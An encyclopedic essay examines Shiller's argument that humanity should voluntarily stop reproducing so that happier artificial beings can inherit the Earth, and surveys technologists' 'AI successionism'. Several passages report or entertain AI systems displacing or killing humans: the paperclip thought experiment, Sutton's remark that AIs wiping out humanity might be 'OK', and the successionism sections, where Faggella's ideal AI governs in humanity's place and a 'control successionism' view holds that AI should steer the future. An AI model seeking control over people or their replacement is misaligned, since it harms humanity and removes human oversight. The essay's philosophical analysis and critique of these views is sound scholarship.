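# Replacement antinatalism: giving up children so that AI successors can inherit the future

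## What replacement antinatalism claims

Replacement antinatalism is the view that people should stop having children and let humanity die out so that artificial or posthuman beings can take its place. A posthuman is a being that humans become or create and that no longer belongs to our species. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (*Bioethics*, 2017) is the fullest academic statement of the view. Shiller argues that once people can design artificial creatures that live significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, humanity should engineer its own extinction and devote its resources to creating and sustaining those creatures. He calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

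"Replacement antinatalism" is a descriptive label that neither Shiller nor any other known defender uses. Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction and opposes replacement, used a broader term, "Silicon Valley pro-extinctionism", in a call for papers. It refers to the view that artificial general intelligence or some other posthuman ought to replace our species in the coming decades. That definition doesn't mention children, so a person could accept it and still have them.

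### Four claims

The view is easier to assess in pieces. It combines four claims:

1. Successors could have better lives than humans.
2. This gives us reason to create them.
3. Humans should then make way for them.
4. The way to do so is to stop having children.

Shiller holds all four, with qualifications. A reader can accept any one of them and still refuse the next.

Shiller assumes more than he argues that successors could live better lives than humans. He supposes that people will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness. He also supposes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out the things that spoil human lives, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could fulfil. Anyone who thinks machines cannot be conscious will reject the first assumption. Shiller calls such doubt very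 reasonable, especially the doubt that anyone could ever know whether a machine was conscious. But he replies that it does not answer the moral question, which sceptics who dislike his conclusion would have to face again if the science of minds improved.

Whether the possibility of a good life is a reason to create it is a moral question that facts about machines cannot settle. Some philosophers think that nobody loses anything by never existing, so the prospect of a happy life is no reason to start one. Shiller makes a comparative claim, that people who can create either beings with much more well-being or beings with much less should create the former if doing so does not require too great a sacrifice. He leaves open what ultimately explains this, and his argument does not require the premise that the world should contain as many happy beings as possible.

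If humans and successors could live side by side without getting in each other's way, people could build the successors and still have children. Shiller argues that humans should make way because land, energy, effort and raw materials are finite, and he thinks artificial creatures would turn them into more well-being than humans do. How far humans must withdraw then depends on how much of these resources they use. He concedes that keeping a token number of people in small communities for the sake of diversity would fit the spirit of his proposal. With such communities, humanity would not be extinct, which suggests that his argument is against a large human population.

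Giving up children is only one way to replace humanity. In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023), Torres describes a future in which genetic engineering produces a new posthuman species within a generation or two, after which the remaining members of *Homo sapiens* die out. People in this scenario still have children, but the children are genetically altered. Someone who favors this future could agree with Shiller about nearly everything and still see no reason for anyone to be childless. Shiller instead proposes that people "forgo natural reproduction" and that their children be artificial.

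### What stopping would involve

Shiller mentions two ways AI successors could replace humans. One is generational replacement, in which the next generation is artificial. The other is a gradual petering out, in which each human generation is significantly smaller than the one before.

How long extinction would take depends on how far births fall. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) imagines a superintelligent machine that persuades everyone on Earth to stop having children, and estimates that the species would die out over about 120 years. Lasting fertility below replacement level would also be enough, though it would take longer. Torres puts the size at which a population becomes too small to persist somewhere between 150 and 40,000 people. If each generation were half the size of the last, which is roughly what an average of one child per woman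 would produce, eight billion people would become fewer than 40,000 after 18 generations and fewer than 150 after 26. At thirty years per generation, that would take 540 to 780 years, and for most of that time a majority of adults could still be parents. In this slow version, "stop having children" applies to the species as a whole and need not bind any particular couple.

Shiller says that his proposal does not justify forcing the change on people who do not want it, and that it does not involve anyone's deliberate suicide. He does not think that anyone should be barred from having natural children, and he allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave the final choice with each person. He is deliberately vague about how strong the "should" in his thesis is. He claims only that replacement is the "good and decent thing" to do, and accepts that humanity might do nothing wrong by declining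 to replace itself.

The view applies only once the better successors are possible, so it gives nobody a reason to avoid parenthood before then. Humans must also be able to die out in relative comfort, because the underlying principle requires sacrifices only when they are comparatively small. Shiller sees no reason why the last generation must feel despair or loneliness, since its members would have one another and their artificial progeny for company, but he offers little evidence for this psychological prediction.

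### How it differs from ordinary antinatalism

Antinatalism is the view that procreation is morally wrong. Its best-known defender, the philosopher David Benatar, argues from the harm that existence does to the person who is born. Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* (2025), an essay by Torres, quotes him on "the harms that await any newborn child", among them pain, grief and death. Benatar accepts that humanity would end if everyone stopped having children, and he welcomes this. But he approves only of a "dying-extinction", in which people choose not to have children, and not of a "killing-extinction". Most antinatalists likewise reject violence. The belief that suicide or even murder can be justified to spare people further suffering is a separate view called pro-mortalism. Replacement antinatalism also holds that people should not have children, but for a different reason. It allows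 that a human child might have a life well worth living, and objects only that the child takes up room that something else could have used better. Shiller's argument, unlike Benatar's, therefore fails if better successors are impossible.

### Terminal and final extinction

The two kinds of antinatalist also want different futures. The difference matches Torres's distinction between terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever, and final extinction, in which the species also leaves no successors.

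Final extinction is thus terminal extinction, the disappearance of the species, with the added condition that no successors remain. Replacement antinatalists want extinction that is terminal but not final. This would happen if the last human died in a world full of thinking machines, because the machines would be successors.

| *Homo sapiens* | Successors | Type of extinction | Who prefers this outcome |
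|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | None | None | Defenders of the human line who want no successors |
| Continues | Exist | None | People who want humans and successors to coexist |
| Dies out | Exist | Terminal, not final | Replacement antinatalists |
| Dies out | None | Terminal and final | Classic antinatalists, and groups such as the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement |

Some people want successors but have no preference between coexistence and replacement. Once successors exist, they do not mind whether humans survive, a position that Torres calls extinction neutralism. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement is in the same row as the classic antinatalists, but for a different reason. It asks people to stop having children because humans damage the biosphere, and intelligent successors might continue that damage.

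The table ranks end states but leaves out how the world reaches them. Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. Making the process peaceful and voluntary answers objections to Going Extinct but not to Being Extinct. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with celibacy, yet thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" because of the happiness it would prevent. Replacement antinatalists can agree with him about a world without successors. But they think that artificial beings would supply the missing happiness, and more of it, so the same refusal could be a kindness once such beings can replace us.

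Much of this disagreement is easy to miss because writers define "humanity" differently. Some define it so broadly that replacement would not count as human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has used it to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have extended "human" to any descendants with at least comparable moral status, biological or not. As Torres argues in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025), two people can say they oppose human extinction while one wants to preserve the species and the other would be happy to see it replaced.

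The broad usage has a serious idea behind it. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, asks what would be left if a virus spread across the Earth and took away everyone's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* would survive, but without complex language, art or science, and many people would say that humanity had not survived. If they are right, what people care about may be a set of capacities, and humanity in that sense could go on without any humans. Whether it would be the same thing in any way that matters is a question for the philosophers who defend the human line. When Shiller writes of the extinction of the human race, he means the species, so he does not use the broad definition to soften his conclusion.

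### How replacement could fail on its own terms

Torres counts at least six types of extinction. One is phyletic extinction, which Mantella explains in *La dictadura del futuro* (2026) as the end of the biological species. Another is premature extinction, which Torres discusses in the FUTURES Podcast episode *Human Extinction w/ Dr. Émile P. Torres & Prof. Steve Fuller* (2023). The type that matters most for replacement is normative extinction, which occurs when humanity has successors but they lack something they ought to have.

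Consciousness is the usual example. Torres asks the reader to imagine a second world exactly like ours, where people play music, run experiments and go to bars, except that none of them has any experiences. On the view that nothing has value unless somebody experiences it, the second world is worthless. If humanity handed the planet to machines of this kind, its extinction would not be final, because it would have successors. On the same view, however, the result would be no better than extinction without successors.

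Machines could also have the wrong aims. In a familiar thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone for the atoms in their bodies. Torres points out that this AI is a successor too, since a successor is anything that comes after us. The paperclip world therefore belongs in the same row of the table as the utopia Shiller hopes for. So does a world of conscious but miserable artificial beings, which would be worse than an empty planet by Shiller's own standard of well-being.

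Mantella stresses that the human species and the things people value about it can each survive without the other. An artificial intelligence might be our spiritual heir after every human has died, while in the film *Planet of the Apes* humans survive but what we would recognise as humanity is gone. Replacement antinatalists hope for the first outcome, which depends on being able to tell a real heir from a convincing imitation. The machines' behaviour might not reveal the difference, since the people in Torres's second world behave exactly as we do. A gradual decline would at least give humans several centuries to look for it, but after terminal extinction, which is by definition permanent, no human would be left to correct a mistake.

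## The argument for replacing humanity with artificial beings

Shiller opens his 2017 paper with people who fear that machines cleverer than we are could end our species. He grants that such machines may be hard to predict and control. But he finds "something selfish" in the fear, because the responsible course may be to bring about our own extinction. Laid out as premises and a conclusion, his argument runs:

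1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way we wish.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the vices and ailments that make human lives worse.
3. So we will be able to create artificial beings whose lives are significantly better than human lives.
4. Resources are finite, and these beings would get more well-being out of them than humans do.
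5. These beings would count among our future generations.
6. If we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who exists (the Future Beneficence Principle).
7. Humanity could die out at comparatively low cost to the people alive at the time.
8. Therefore, once such beings are possible, we should bring about our own extinction and devote our resources to them.

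Shiller takes the claims about technology for granted and puts most of his effort into the Future Beneficence Principle. He never states as a separate step that artificial beings count among our future generations. The argument needs this step because a person could believe that we owe our descendants a great deal and still deny that a machine can be a descendant.

### What the technology must deliver

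Besides being happy, the artificial minds Shiller imagines could have free will in whatever sense humans have it, fall in love, write novels full of self-doubt and enjoy the beauty of a theorem. His basic reason for expecting this, given in a footnote, is that engineers are getting better at copying the functions of neurons. If neurons control everything we do, then artificial neurons in the right arrangement should produce a creature that acts as we do. He leaves open whether it would also feel anything, but thinks there would be "considerable pressure" to suppose so, much as we credit animals with experiences when they behave like us and similar processes cause the behaviour.

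Shiller is optimistic that artificial beings could be made without our faults because he attributes those faults to evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. As a result, our joints ache, our minds dull with age, we want to be people we cannot be, and we are cruel to outsiders for arbitrary reasons. Shiller thinks an intelligent being need not have any of these faults. For a more detailed account of how badly human lives go, he refers the reader to Benatar's *Better Never to Have Been*, the best-known book of classic antinatalism.

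Designing better successors requires separating our good traits from our bad ones. That seems easy for arthritis but harder for grief, since a creature that loved someone and felt nothing at their death might not have loved them in the way we value. Shiller's argument requires only a significant improvement, though, and removing disease and decay might be enough.

### Harming the future and failing to improve it

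Most people think it would be wrong to wreck the climate for a modest economic gain. Shiller turns this judgement into a Future Nonmaleficence Principle: we should not improve our own well-being if doing so would lower the well-being of future generations by far more, even if our choice changes who those generations are.

He adds the last clause because of the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit and other philosophers raised in the 1970s and 1980s. Who exists depends on which people have children together, and when, so any large policy changes who is alive a few generations later. Suppose a country can either conserve its resources or use them up. If it conserves them, the people alive two centuries later have lives worth 80 on some scale of well-being. If it uses them up, a different set of people have lives worth 40, which are hard but still worth living. The policy did not leave these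 people worse off, because they would never have been born under the other one. Shiller counts them as having benefited. Using up the resources still seems wrong, so the reason it is wrong cannot be that it harms any particular person.

Shiller never says what wrongness consists in. His argument requires only that a choice can be wrong because of how well different possible populations would fare. Replacing humanity involves a choice between different populations, since the humans who would be born if humanity continued are not the beings who would exist if it stopped.

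The Future Nonmaleficence Principle only forbids us to make things worse. To argue that we also have a reason to make things better, Shiller examines the distinctions a critic might draw between the two.

One is the distinction between doing and allowing. People who decline to make a sacrifice for the future seem merely to allow it to be worse, while people who enrich themselves at its expense make it worse. Shiller calls the distinction "highly suspect" and thinks it gets its appeal from the difference between intending a result and merely foreseeing it, which doesn't help here because neither principle mentions intentions. But many people think that killing is worse than letting die even when the intentions are the same, and he gives them little reason to change their minds. Still, the distinction may not help opponents of replacement much, because having children is something people do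 and hardly counts as merely allowing an outcome.

A critic might say instead that we must not lower anyone's well-being but need not raise it. Shiller answers that our choices about the far future rarely do either, because they change which people will exist. A rule against lowering well-being must then forbid choosing the future with less of it. In the example above, forbidding the future at 40 is the same as requiring the future at 80.

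The two instructions differ only if the future has a default course. Perhaps we must not make the future worse than it would be on that course, but may decline to make it better. Shiller doubts in a footnote that any such course exists when the shape of the future depends so heavily on what we choose. He may be conceding too little, since humans have always had children and would presumably go on having them if nobody intervened, which looks like a default. But if a critic takes business as usual as the baseline, that includes burning fossil fuels, and cutting emissions becomes an optional improvement. To hold that we must cut emissions and still resist replacement, the critic needs to justify a baseline that includes parenthood but excludes pollution.

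Shiller also argues that benefits must have some moral weight, because we would not like the results of caring only about harm. Nearly every large policy does some good and some damage in the far future. If only the damage counted, we could hardly do anything, including things that would improve the future on the whole.

The appeal to mixed policies proves less than he needs. It supports only the claim that benefits can make up for harms in a policy we are adopting for other reasons. The Future Beneficence Principle also requires that benefits give us a reason to make sacrifices to bring them about, and that doesn't follow. The argument about raising and lowering well-being is therefore the more important of the two.

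### From embryos to artificial children

Shiller borrows an idea from reproductive ethics to apply his principle to machines. In 2001 the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed a principle of procreative beneficence, which says that parents who can choose among possible children should select the one they expect to have the best life, or a life at least as good as the others'. He was thinking of medical choices, such as using genetic tests to decide which embryo to implant. The non-identity problem arises here within a single family, because parents who pick one embryo over another do not make any child better off than that child would otherwise have been. Savulescu still thinks they have reason to pick the better life.

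Shiller includes an artificial child among the candidates. If its life would be better than that of any biological child, the principle seems to favour it. He considers it morally irrelevant that the child would be made of silicon and would not come from a human body. This is the closest he comes to defending the claim that artificial beings count among our future generations.

Extending the principle to machines is a bigger step than it may appear. Savulescu and Kahane (2009), in *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance of the best life*, state the principle for couples who have decided to have a child, and compare the possible children by what one would expect from their genetic endowment. A machine has no genetic endowment, but that may be only a matter of wording, since parents who care how a child's life goes need not care whether genes or engineers shaped it. The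 condition that the couple has decided to have a child is a substantive limit, because the principle only ranks the children they could have. It gives them no reason to have a child and no guidance on how many to have, whereas replacement involves whole populations whose size is up for choice.

Parents who select an embryo also give up relatively little, since they still have a child of the kind they wanted. Someone who wants a human child and accepts an artificial one gives up much more, unless the artificial one can offer something comparable. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that constructing beings with a mix of human and non-human qualities could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. If so, the last human generation might lose less than one would expect. But this is a reason to create artificial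 offspring, and people who accept it could have human children as well.

Not all criticisms of procreative beneficence weaken Shiller's argument. Some critics say that parents need only choose a child who is "good enough", not the best one. *First, Do No Harm* defends *generalised procreative non-maleficence*, which combines this idea with attention to how the child will affect other people. If parents need only aim for a good enough life, most human children meet that standard, whether or not a better artificial candidate exists. By contrast, Petersen objects in *On the partiality of procreative beneficence* that the principle favours the chosen child over everyone else without adequate justification. Shiller can agree, because his principle concerns future generations as a whole.

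Because of this wider concern, Shiller does not rest his case on Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence. In a footnote, he says that the principle would provide most of the support his argument needs, but that the reasons for replacement come from every later generation as well as the next one. If artificial beings could establish a lasting utopia, its advantages would keep accumulating, and the reason to bring it about would grow with them.

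### What the thesis asks for

Shiller concludes that "we should engineer the extinction of the human race". "Engineer" is a harsh word here, since he would leave the change voluntary and does not insist that it is a duty.

Shiller's requirement that the last humans be comfortable follows from the Future Beneficence Principle, but his requirement of consent does not. If replacement would require little sacrifice from everyone except a few unwilling parents, the principle does not explain why their refusal should prevent it. Shiller has to appeal to a separate right to reproductive autonomy, and he does not say how much well-being that right could outweigh.

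"Comparatively" is also unclear. Suppose that replacement causes the living a one-time loss of 1,000 units of well-being and gives each later generation 100 more than it would otherwise have had. After ten generations the gain equals the loss, and after a thousand it is a hundred times as large. If a loss counts as comparatively small whenever the gain is much larger, a lasting utopia could justify almost any sacrifice. Shiller evidently does not want this, since he requires that humanity be able to die out in relative comfort. But then replacement has to be tolerable for the last humans, however happy their successors would be.

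Robert Nozick raised a well-known version of this worry. He imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains enormously more from any sacrifice than others lose, and objected that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom suggest in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that some digital minds could be utility monsters. Shiller's limit on sacrifices protects people who are already alive from this, but it does not reserve land or energy for humans who have not yet been born, which is the issue his argument from efficiency addresses.

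That argument also applies to other animals. In another footnote, Shiller describes a stronger thesis, which he considers about as plausible, that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth and devote the resources to artificial creatures. He writes that wild animals lead "desperate and uncertain lives" and that replacing them would end an immense amount of suffering. This is consistent with his argument about humans, because if a being's claim to resources depends on how well it can live on them, a deer has a weaker claim than a person. Readers who find the stronger thesis absurd may want to re-examine the premises, because he reaches it by the same reasoning.

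### Imperfect lives

The rest of the paper mostly responds to three objections. The first is that imperfection makes our lives better. A life without illness, failure or foolishness might lack depth, and perhaps only creatures with real limits can achieve anything difficult.

Shiller agrees that constraints can improve a life, but replies that designers could give artificial creatures whichever constraints are good for them, including mortality, gambling problems or a neurotic tendency to fail at love. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if evolution had given humans exactly the right amount of misery or exactly the right lifespan. We also don't act as though it had, since parents don't teach their children to mismanage money so that they will value solvency more later.

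This is convincing about cancer and cruelty. But it is easier to show that humans are not at the best possible point than to find that point, and designers would have to know which hardships deepen a life and which only make it worse. Shiller started from the assumption that leaving out our faults would be comparatively easy, but designers might have to keep some of them, in the right amounts.

Shiller also treats imperfection as having an optimal amount, which not everyone who raises the objection would accept. He cites Elizabeth Barnes's *Disability, Minority, and Difference* (2009) as a source of the objection. According to the abstract in PhilArchive's reference list for Shiller's paper, Barnes develops an account on which disability is in no way suboptimal. On such an account, some of what Shiller calls limitations are just differences, and a designer who removed them would not make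 anyone's life better.

### Improving humans instead

Shiller argues that creating artificial beings will probably be easier than fixing humans. Medicine has advanced greatly in the past century, and genetic manipulation might eventually cure our psychological faults, but evolution did not build our bodies to be easy to repair. Genes and environment interact in such complicated ways that removing one fault may create a larger problem elsewhere. He adds that we are making much faster progress towards artificial intelligence than towards curing our emotional troubles.

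The comparison leaves out the advantage that we already know humans are conscious, and it would be strange to doubt that a healthier, longer-lived human was too. Someone building an artificial being has to produce consciousness as well as happiness, and has to know that they have succeeded. Modestly improving humans might therefore be better than building beings that could be much happier but might have no experiences at all. Progress in artificial intelligence does not settle this, because a machine could become very capable without becoming happy.

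Shiller's second reply is that humans take a lot of resources to sustain. This would hold even if perfecting humans took no longer than creating artificial beings. Growing food for humans has taken over a large share of the Earth's surface, and the way they like to live takes up space and property. Artificial creatures that needed no organic material could make the same resources go much further.

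Shiller's argument here depends on how much energy humans and artificial people would use, but he gives no figures. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day runs on just under 100 watts. Farming, housing and transport raise the energy needed to support a human life far above that, but an artificial person would also need energy beyond what its mind used, and nobody knows how much power a mind with a rich emotional life would use. Much of what Shiller counts against humans also comes from how they live, which they could change without dying out. He considers medicine, genetics, social engineering and psychiatry, but does not discuss moving human minds onto computers. If that were possible, a person could give up the body and its appetite. It would raise the same doubts about machine consciousness as his own proposal, as well as the question of whether the person had survived the move. But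 anyone who already assumes that we can make artificial minds like ours in every morally relevant way has little basis for dismissing it.

### Diversity

The third objection is that humans add to the variety of the world, so we should preserve them for the same reasons we preserve gorillas, giant pandas and blue whales. We do not wipe out whales just because something else could make better use of the sea. Shiller concedes that something of value would be lost if we filled the Earth with identical artificial creatures, however happy. He then gives several replies that are hard to reconcile with each other.

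He begins by arguing that artificial creatures could vary more than humans do, since humans share one physiology and a fairly narrow range of goals. This would satisfy someone who wants the world to contain as many kinds of things as possible. But people who want to save the blue whale usually value that particular species, so they would not accept its extinction in exchange for two new ones. They can feel the same way about humans.

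For readers who prefer natural variety to artificial variety, Shiller points out that humanity has been a disaster for other species. He suggests that we could support a large artificial population on part of the Earth and return the rest to nature. But artificial beings could not use the land returned to nature, and he says in a footnote that eradicating all animal life would be about as plausible as eradicating humanity. If so, his argument would also require giving up the restored wilderness.

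Shiller also suggests that it may be unfair to create beings who are worse off just to increase diversity. He argues that we may value disabled people's place in a population without its being permissible to disable anyone. The two cases are not very similar, because a person who becomes disabled can object to the change. A human child has no better life of its own to compare with, since the alternative was that somebody else would exist. By Shiller's own account of the non-identity problem, the child has benefited if its life is worth living. He could say that choosing the worse-off being is wrong for some other reason, but then his objection would no longer be about unfairness and would only restate the Future Beneficence Principle.

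In his last reply, he concedes that small communities of humans could remain. If preserving a species has value in itself, he thinks, we are unlikely to need more than a few of its members. Even 40,000 people, the upper end of Torres's range for a population too small to persist, would be one in 200,000 of a world population of eight billion, so the concession would require almost no resources. But it means he can no longer appeal to fairness. If it is unfair to create worse-off beings for the sake of diversity, it is unfair to the children born in those communities, whose lives would serve that purpose.

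### Reading the argument as a reductio

Shiller knows that many readers will find his conclusion harder to believe than any of his premises. He allows them to read the paper as a reductio, an argument that discredits its premises by showing that they lead to an unacceptable conclusion. Such readers must then say which premise is false, and he sees three natural places to disagree.

Opponents of the argument could deny that we will be able to create artificial minds, or that we could ever know we had done so, though a better science of the mind might refute this objection.

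Critics could also deny that we owe much to future generations. Some philosophers have defended versions of this view in response to the non-identity problem, but Shiller considers it extreme. His critics need only a more moderate view. They could accept that we must not leave our descendants a ruined planet and must ensure that their lives are good, without accepting that we must replace them whenever something better becomes available. This roughly follows from requiring good enough lives instead of the best ones.

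The remaining option is to say that humans have a kind of value that nothing else could provide. Shiller finds it hard to see what this could be. Artificial beings by definition cannot be natural, in the sense of having come from undirected natural forces, but he thinks it would be ad hoc to treat naturalness as a chief virtue.

He looks for something irreplaceable among human qualities, but it might instead be a relation between us and those who come after us. In *Eigenism*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026) proposes that an agent should multiply each being's well-being by how far that being carries on the agent's own pattern of identity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and add up the results. Utilitarians in effect give every sentient creature a weight of 1, and Hendrycks observes that an AI which did so would be willing to be replaced by any system that produced slightly more well-being.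 Unequal weights can change the answer. In an invented example, human descendants have a well-being of 50 and a connection to us of 0.4, so each contributes 20. An artificial being with a well-being of 90 and a connection of 0.1 contributes only 9. But if engineers gave the artificial being enough of our memories and culture to raise its connection to 0.3, it would contribute 27, and replacement would again be the better option.

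Shiller would probably call the weights a bias. He ends by warning that creatures attached to their own existence are likely to resist his conclusion for bad reasons, and he compares favouring our species to favouring our own sex or race. The warning makes the reductio harder to use, since readers who reject the premises because they find the conclusion appalling are relying on the reaction he distrusts. But he is assuming that attachment to humanity is a prejudice, which is disputed. Most people do not regard a parent's special concern for a child as a prejudice, and it would take a separate argument to show whether concern for the human line is more like that or more like racism.

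### Shiller's later writing

Shiller has since worked on digital minds at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. In his later writing, he neither restates nor withdraws the Artificial Replacement Thesis. In *The importance of getting digital consciousness right*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he still sees advantages in a largely digital population. He writes that gradually shifting from humans to digital minds could let the Earth's population grow without destroying nature, and that it would probably be comparatively easy to make digital citizens healthy, benevolent and happy.

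His main concern in the post, though, is that we might fill the future with "zombies", systems that act as we do but experience nothing. Companies could sell artificial friends, the public could come to believe that these friends were conscious, and later generations could find that belief very hard to reverse. He calls such a future "deeply tragic" and says that avoiding it may matter as much as avoiding a disaster that wipes out our species.

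He has also become more cautious about the inference in his 2017 footnote that a mind made of artificial parts that do the work of neurons would feel. In *Functionalism, Integrity, and Digital Consciousness* (2024; abstract on his PhilPeople page), he argues that a digital system with the right functional organisation would not necessarily be conscious, even if consciousness arises from functional relationships. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Shiller describes himself as sceptical of functionalism about consciousness, the view that a state is conscious because of the role it plays, though he knows of no better alternative.

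These doubts don't undermine the 2017 argument, because its conclusion applies only once we can create beings with better lives. But they make it harder to know when we can. In the 2022 post, he thought experts were unlikely to agree within the next thirty years on which systems are conscious, and he warned that we might never be able to tell whether we were heading for a future of zombies.

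## Who holds the view, and who holds only part of it

Shiller made four claims in print: that successors could have better lives, that this is a reason to create them, that humans should make way for them, and that people should do so by having no more children. The people whom journalists and critics usually name alongside him are mostly technologists, and they defend AI successionism, the wider view that AI should inherit the future from humanity. Checking each person's statements against the four claims shows who agrees with Shiller.

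### What five technologists have said

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Mind Children* in 1988. The title refers to intelligent machines, which he regards as humanity's offspring. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, another essay by Torres, quotes a 1989 article in which Moravec calls himself an author who "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century" and who suggests how to help the process along. He expects machines to take over their own design and construction and then no longer need the human society that produced them. That amounts to welcoming successors and accepting our disappearance, but childlessness would end humanity too slowly to fit his schedule. If everyone had stopped having children in 1989, the last humans would have died around 2109, going by Torres's estimate of 120 years, which is after Moravec's century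 ends.

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, arguing that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that things will almost certainly go well if people leave digital minds free. The wording is Tegmark's summary, though writers often print it as a quotation from Page. Page also accused Elon Musk, who disagreed with him, of "speciesism", or prejudice in favour of one's own species. Torres interprets Page as wanting humans to build their successors and "step aside", but the views Tegmark reports don't require that, since people could leave digital minds free and go on living beside them.

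Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has said that succession to AI is inevitable, that the machines may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist. He was more guarded when David A. Price interviewed him for a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts. Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that he saw nothing sacred about human DNA. He said "I think it would be OK" if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, but he did not say that they were.

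Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, goes further than Sutton on what we should build. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) quotes him defining a "worthy successor" as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, control the government and decide the future path of life. Faggella thinks creating one should ultimately be the only moral aim of artificial general intelligence.

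Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as "Beff Jezos", founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. Someone asked him on X whether the consciousness that e/acc hopes to preserve could be something other than human. "Yes. Correct," he replied, adding that he was personally working on moving it into inorganic matter. He has also said in a podcast that humans are poorly adapted to life on other planets, so some other form of life will settle them. The movement's public statements are mixed. In one issue of its newsletter, it denies wanting to get rid of humans and calls human flourishing a core value, while in another it says that e/acc "isn't human-centric".

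None of the five asks people to stop having children in the statements that Torres and Price quote. The e/acc supporter who comes closest to the subject is Garry Tan, chief executive of the start-up investor Y Combinator, who posted that "more tech means more humans", the reverse of what Shiller proposes. Sutton asked Price whether a parent would want a button that turned a child off when it misbehaved, and suggested that people who insist on controlling AI want such a button. In making the comparison, he takes for granted that having a child is normal. The AI partners that Faggella describes in his essay *Muses, not Sirens* might well reduce births, but he recommends them as a spur to men's work.

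| | Could successors be better than us? | Should we create them? | Should humans make way? | Should people stop having children? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shiller | Yes, they could live better lives | Yes | Yes, voluntarily | Yes |
| Moravec | Yes, they will outdo us | Yes | Yes | No known statement |
| Page, as Tegmark reports him | Yes, the next step in evolution | Yes | We should leave digital minds free | No known statement |
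| Sutton | Possibly | Their arrival is inevitable | We should not resist | No known statement |
| Faggella | Yes, in ability and moral value | Yes, above all else | Yes, at least from power | No known statement |
| Verdon | Yes, they will be fitter for space | Yes, as soon as possible | Consciousness need not stay human | No known statement |

Even the people in the first column agree less than they seem to. Shiller means that successors would be happier and lead better lives. Moravec and Verdon mainly mean that they would be more capable, and Sutton talks about how interesting humans are compared with what might come next. Greater ability does not guarantee a better life, so their reasons for welcoming successors do not establish the premise Shiller needs.

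Moravec and Sutton don't discuss births, and their forecasts help explain why. They expect machines to displace us whatever we decide, and if that's right, nobody has to give up anything to make room for the machines. The withdrawal Shiller proposes, by contrast, requires people to choose to have fewer children or none.

### Control and experience

AI could succeed humanity in two ways. Control successionism is the view that AI systems should steer the future in place of humans. Experiential successionism is the view that AIs could replace organic life, including humans, as the beings whose experiences make the world good or bad, so that a universe without organic life could be better than ours.

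Mild control successionists think some institutions would work better if incorruptible AI systems ran them, much as people already accept that independent courts should overrule politicians. Those with a stronger version of the view think humans should not make the important choices at all, even about their own lives. Neither version requires humans to die out. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, vastly superior machines called Minds run a civilisation in which humans live comfortably and have children if they like. Someone who wanted that future would be a control successionist and could still have a large family.

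Faggella's definition of a worthy successor is mostly about who should govern and decide where life goes next. The word "successor" can also cover futures in which humans are still around. On his podcast, *The Trajectory*, Faggella asks guests what should come after humanity. Joe Carlsmith, a senior advisor at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, spoke in a personal capacity on an episode titled *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, and a civilisation of that kind could include many humans.

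Shiller proposes experiential succession without any loss of human control. Humans would decide whether to withdraw, and they would remain in charge at least until there were too few of them to govern. He is concerned with who will live in the future and says little about who will govern it. Replacement antinatalism therefore depends on the experiential view, and most of what Faggella and Sutton say about power is irrelevant to it.

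Even the experiential view includes just the first of the four claims, because "a world of AIs could be better" only compares two worlds.

### Lanier's reports about children

Almost all the evidence that people in AI draw conclusions about parenthood comes from Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual-reality pioneer who works at Microsoft but does not speak for the company. He described the idea three times in 2025.

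In a March 2025 *New Yorker* essay, Lanier mentioned a "crazy" idea that he had heard at conferences on AI, according to which becoming a parent makes a person too loyal to humanity. He said more in April in a *Vox* interview, The Gray Area's *Will AI become God?* (2025). According to Torres, who quotes from it, Lanier said he meets many people working in AI who think it would be good to wipe out people. He said some of them do not want a "bio baby" because it might make them feel attached to the biological world. They consider it more important to be committed to the AI of the future, "and so to have human babies is fundamentally unethical". Lanier does not share this reasoning.

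Later that year he told Price that AI researchers often voiced such sentiments at dinners and parties. He said these researchers think a "mind virus" makes people favour humans over AI, when "clearly what we should do is get out of the way".

If the reports are accurate, some people in AI believe that having children is wrong because of AI, but their reason differs from Shiller's. His concerns resources and applies only once better successors are possible. The people Lanier describes object to how a child changes its parents' loyalties, which is already a reason against having children today, especially for those who build AI. If having a child made an influential researcher determined to keep humans in charge, that might considerably change what a company builds, even though one more baby hardly affects the world's supply of energy. Religious orders have asked for celibacy on similar grounds,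 so that a family does not compete with the calling.

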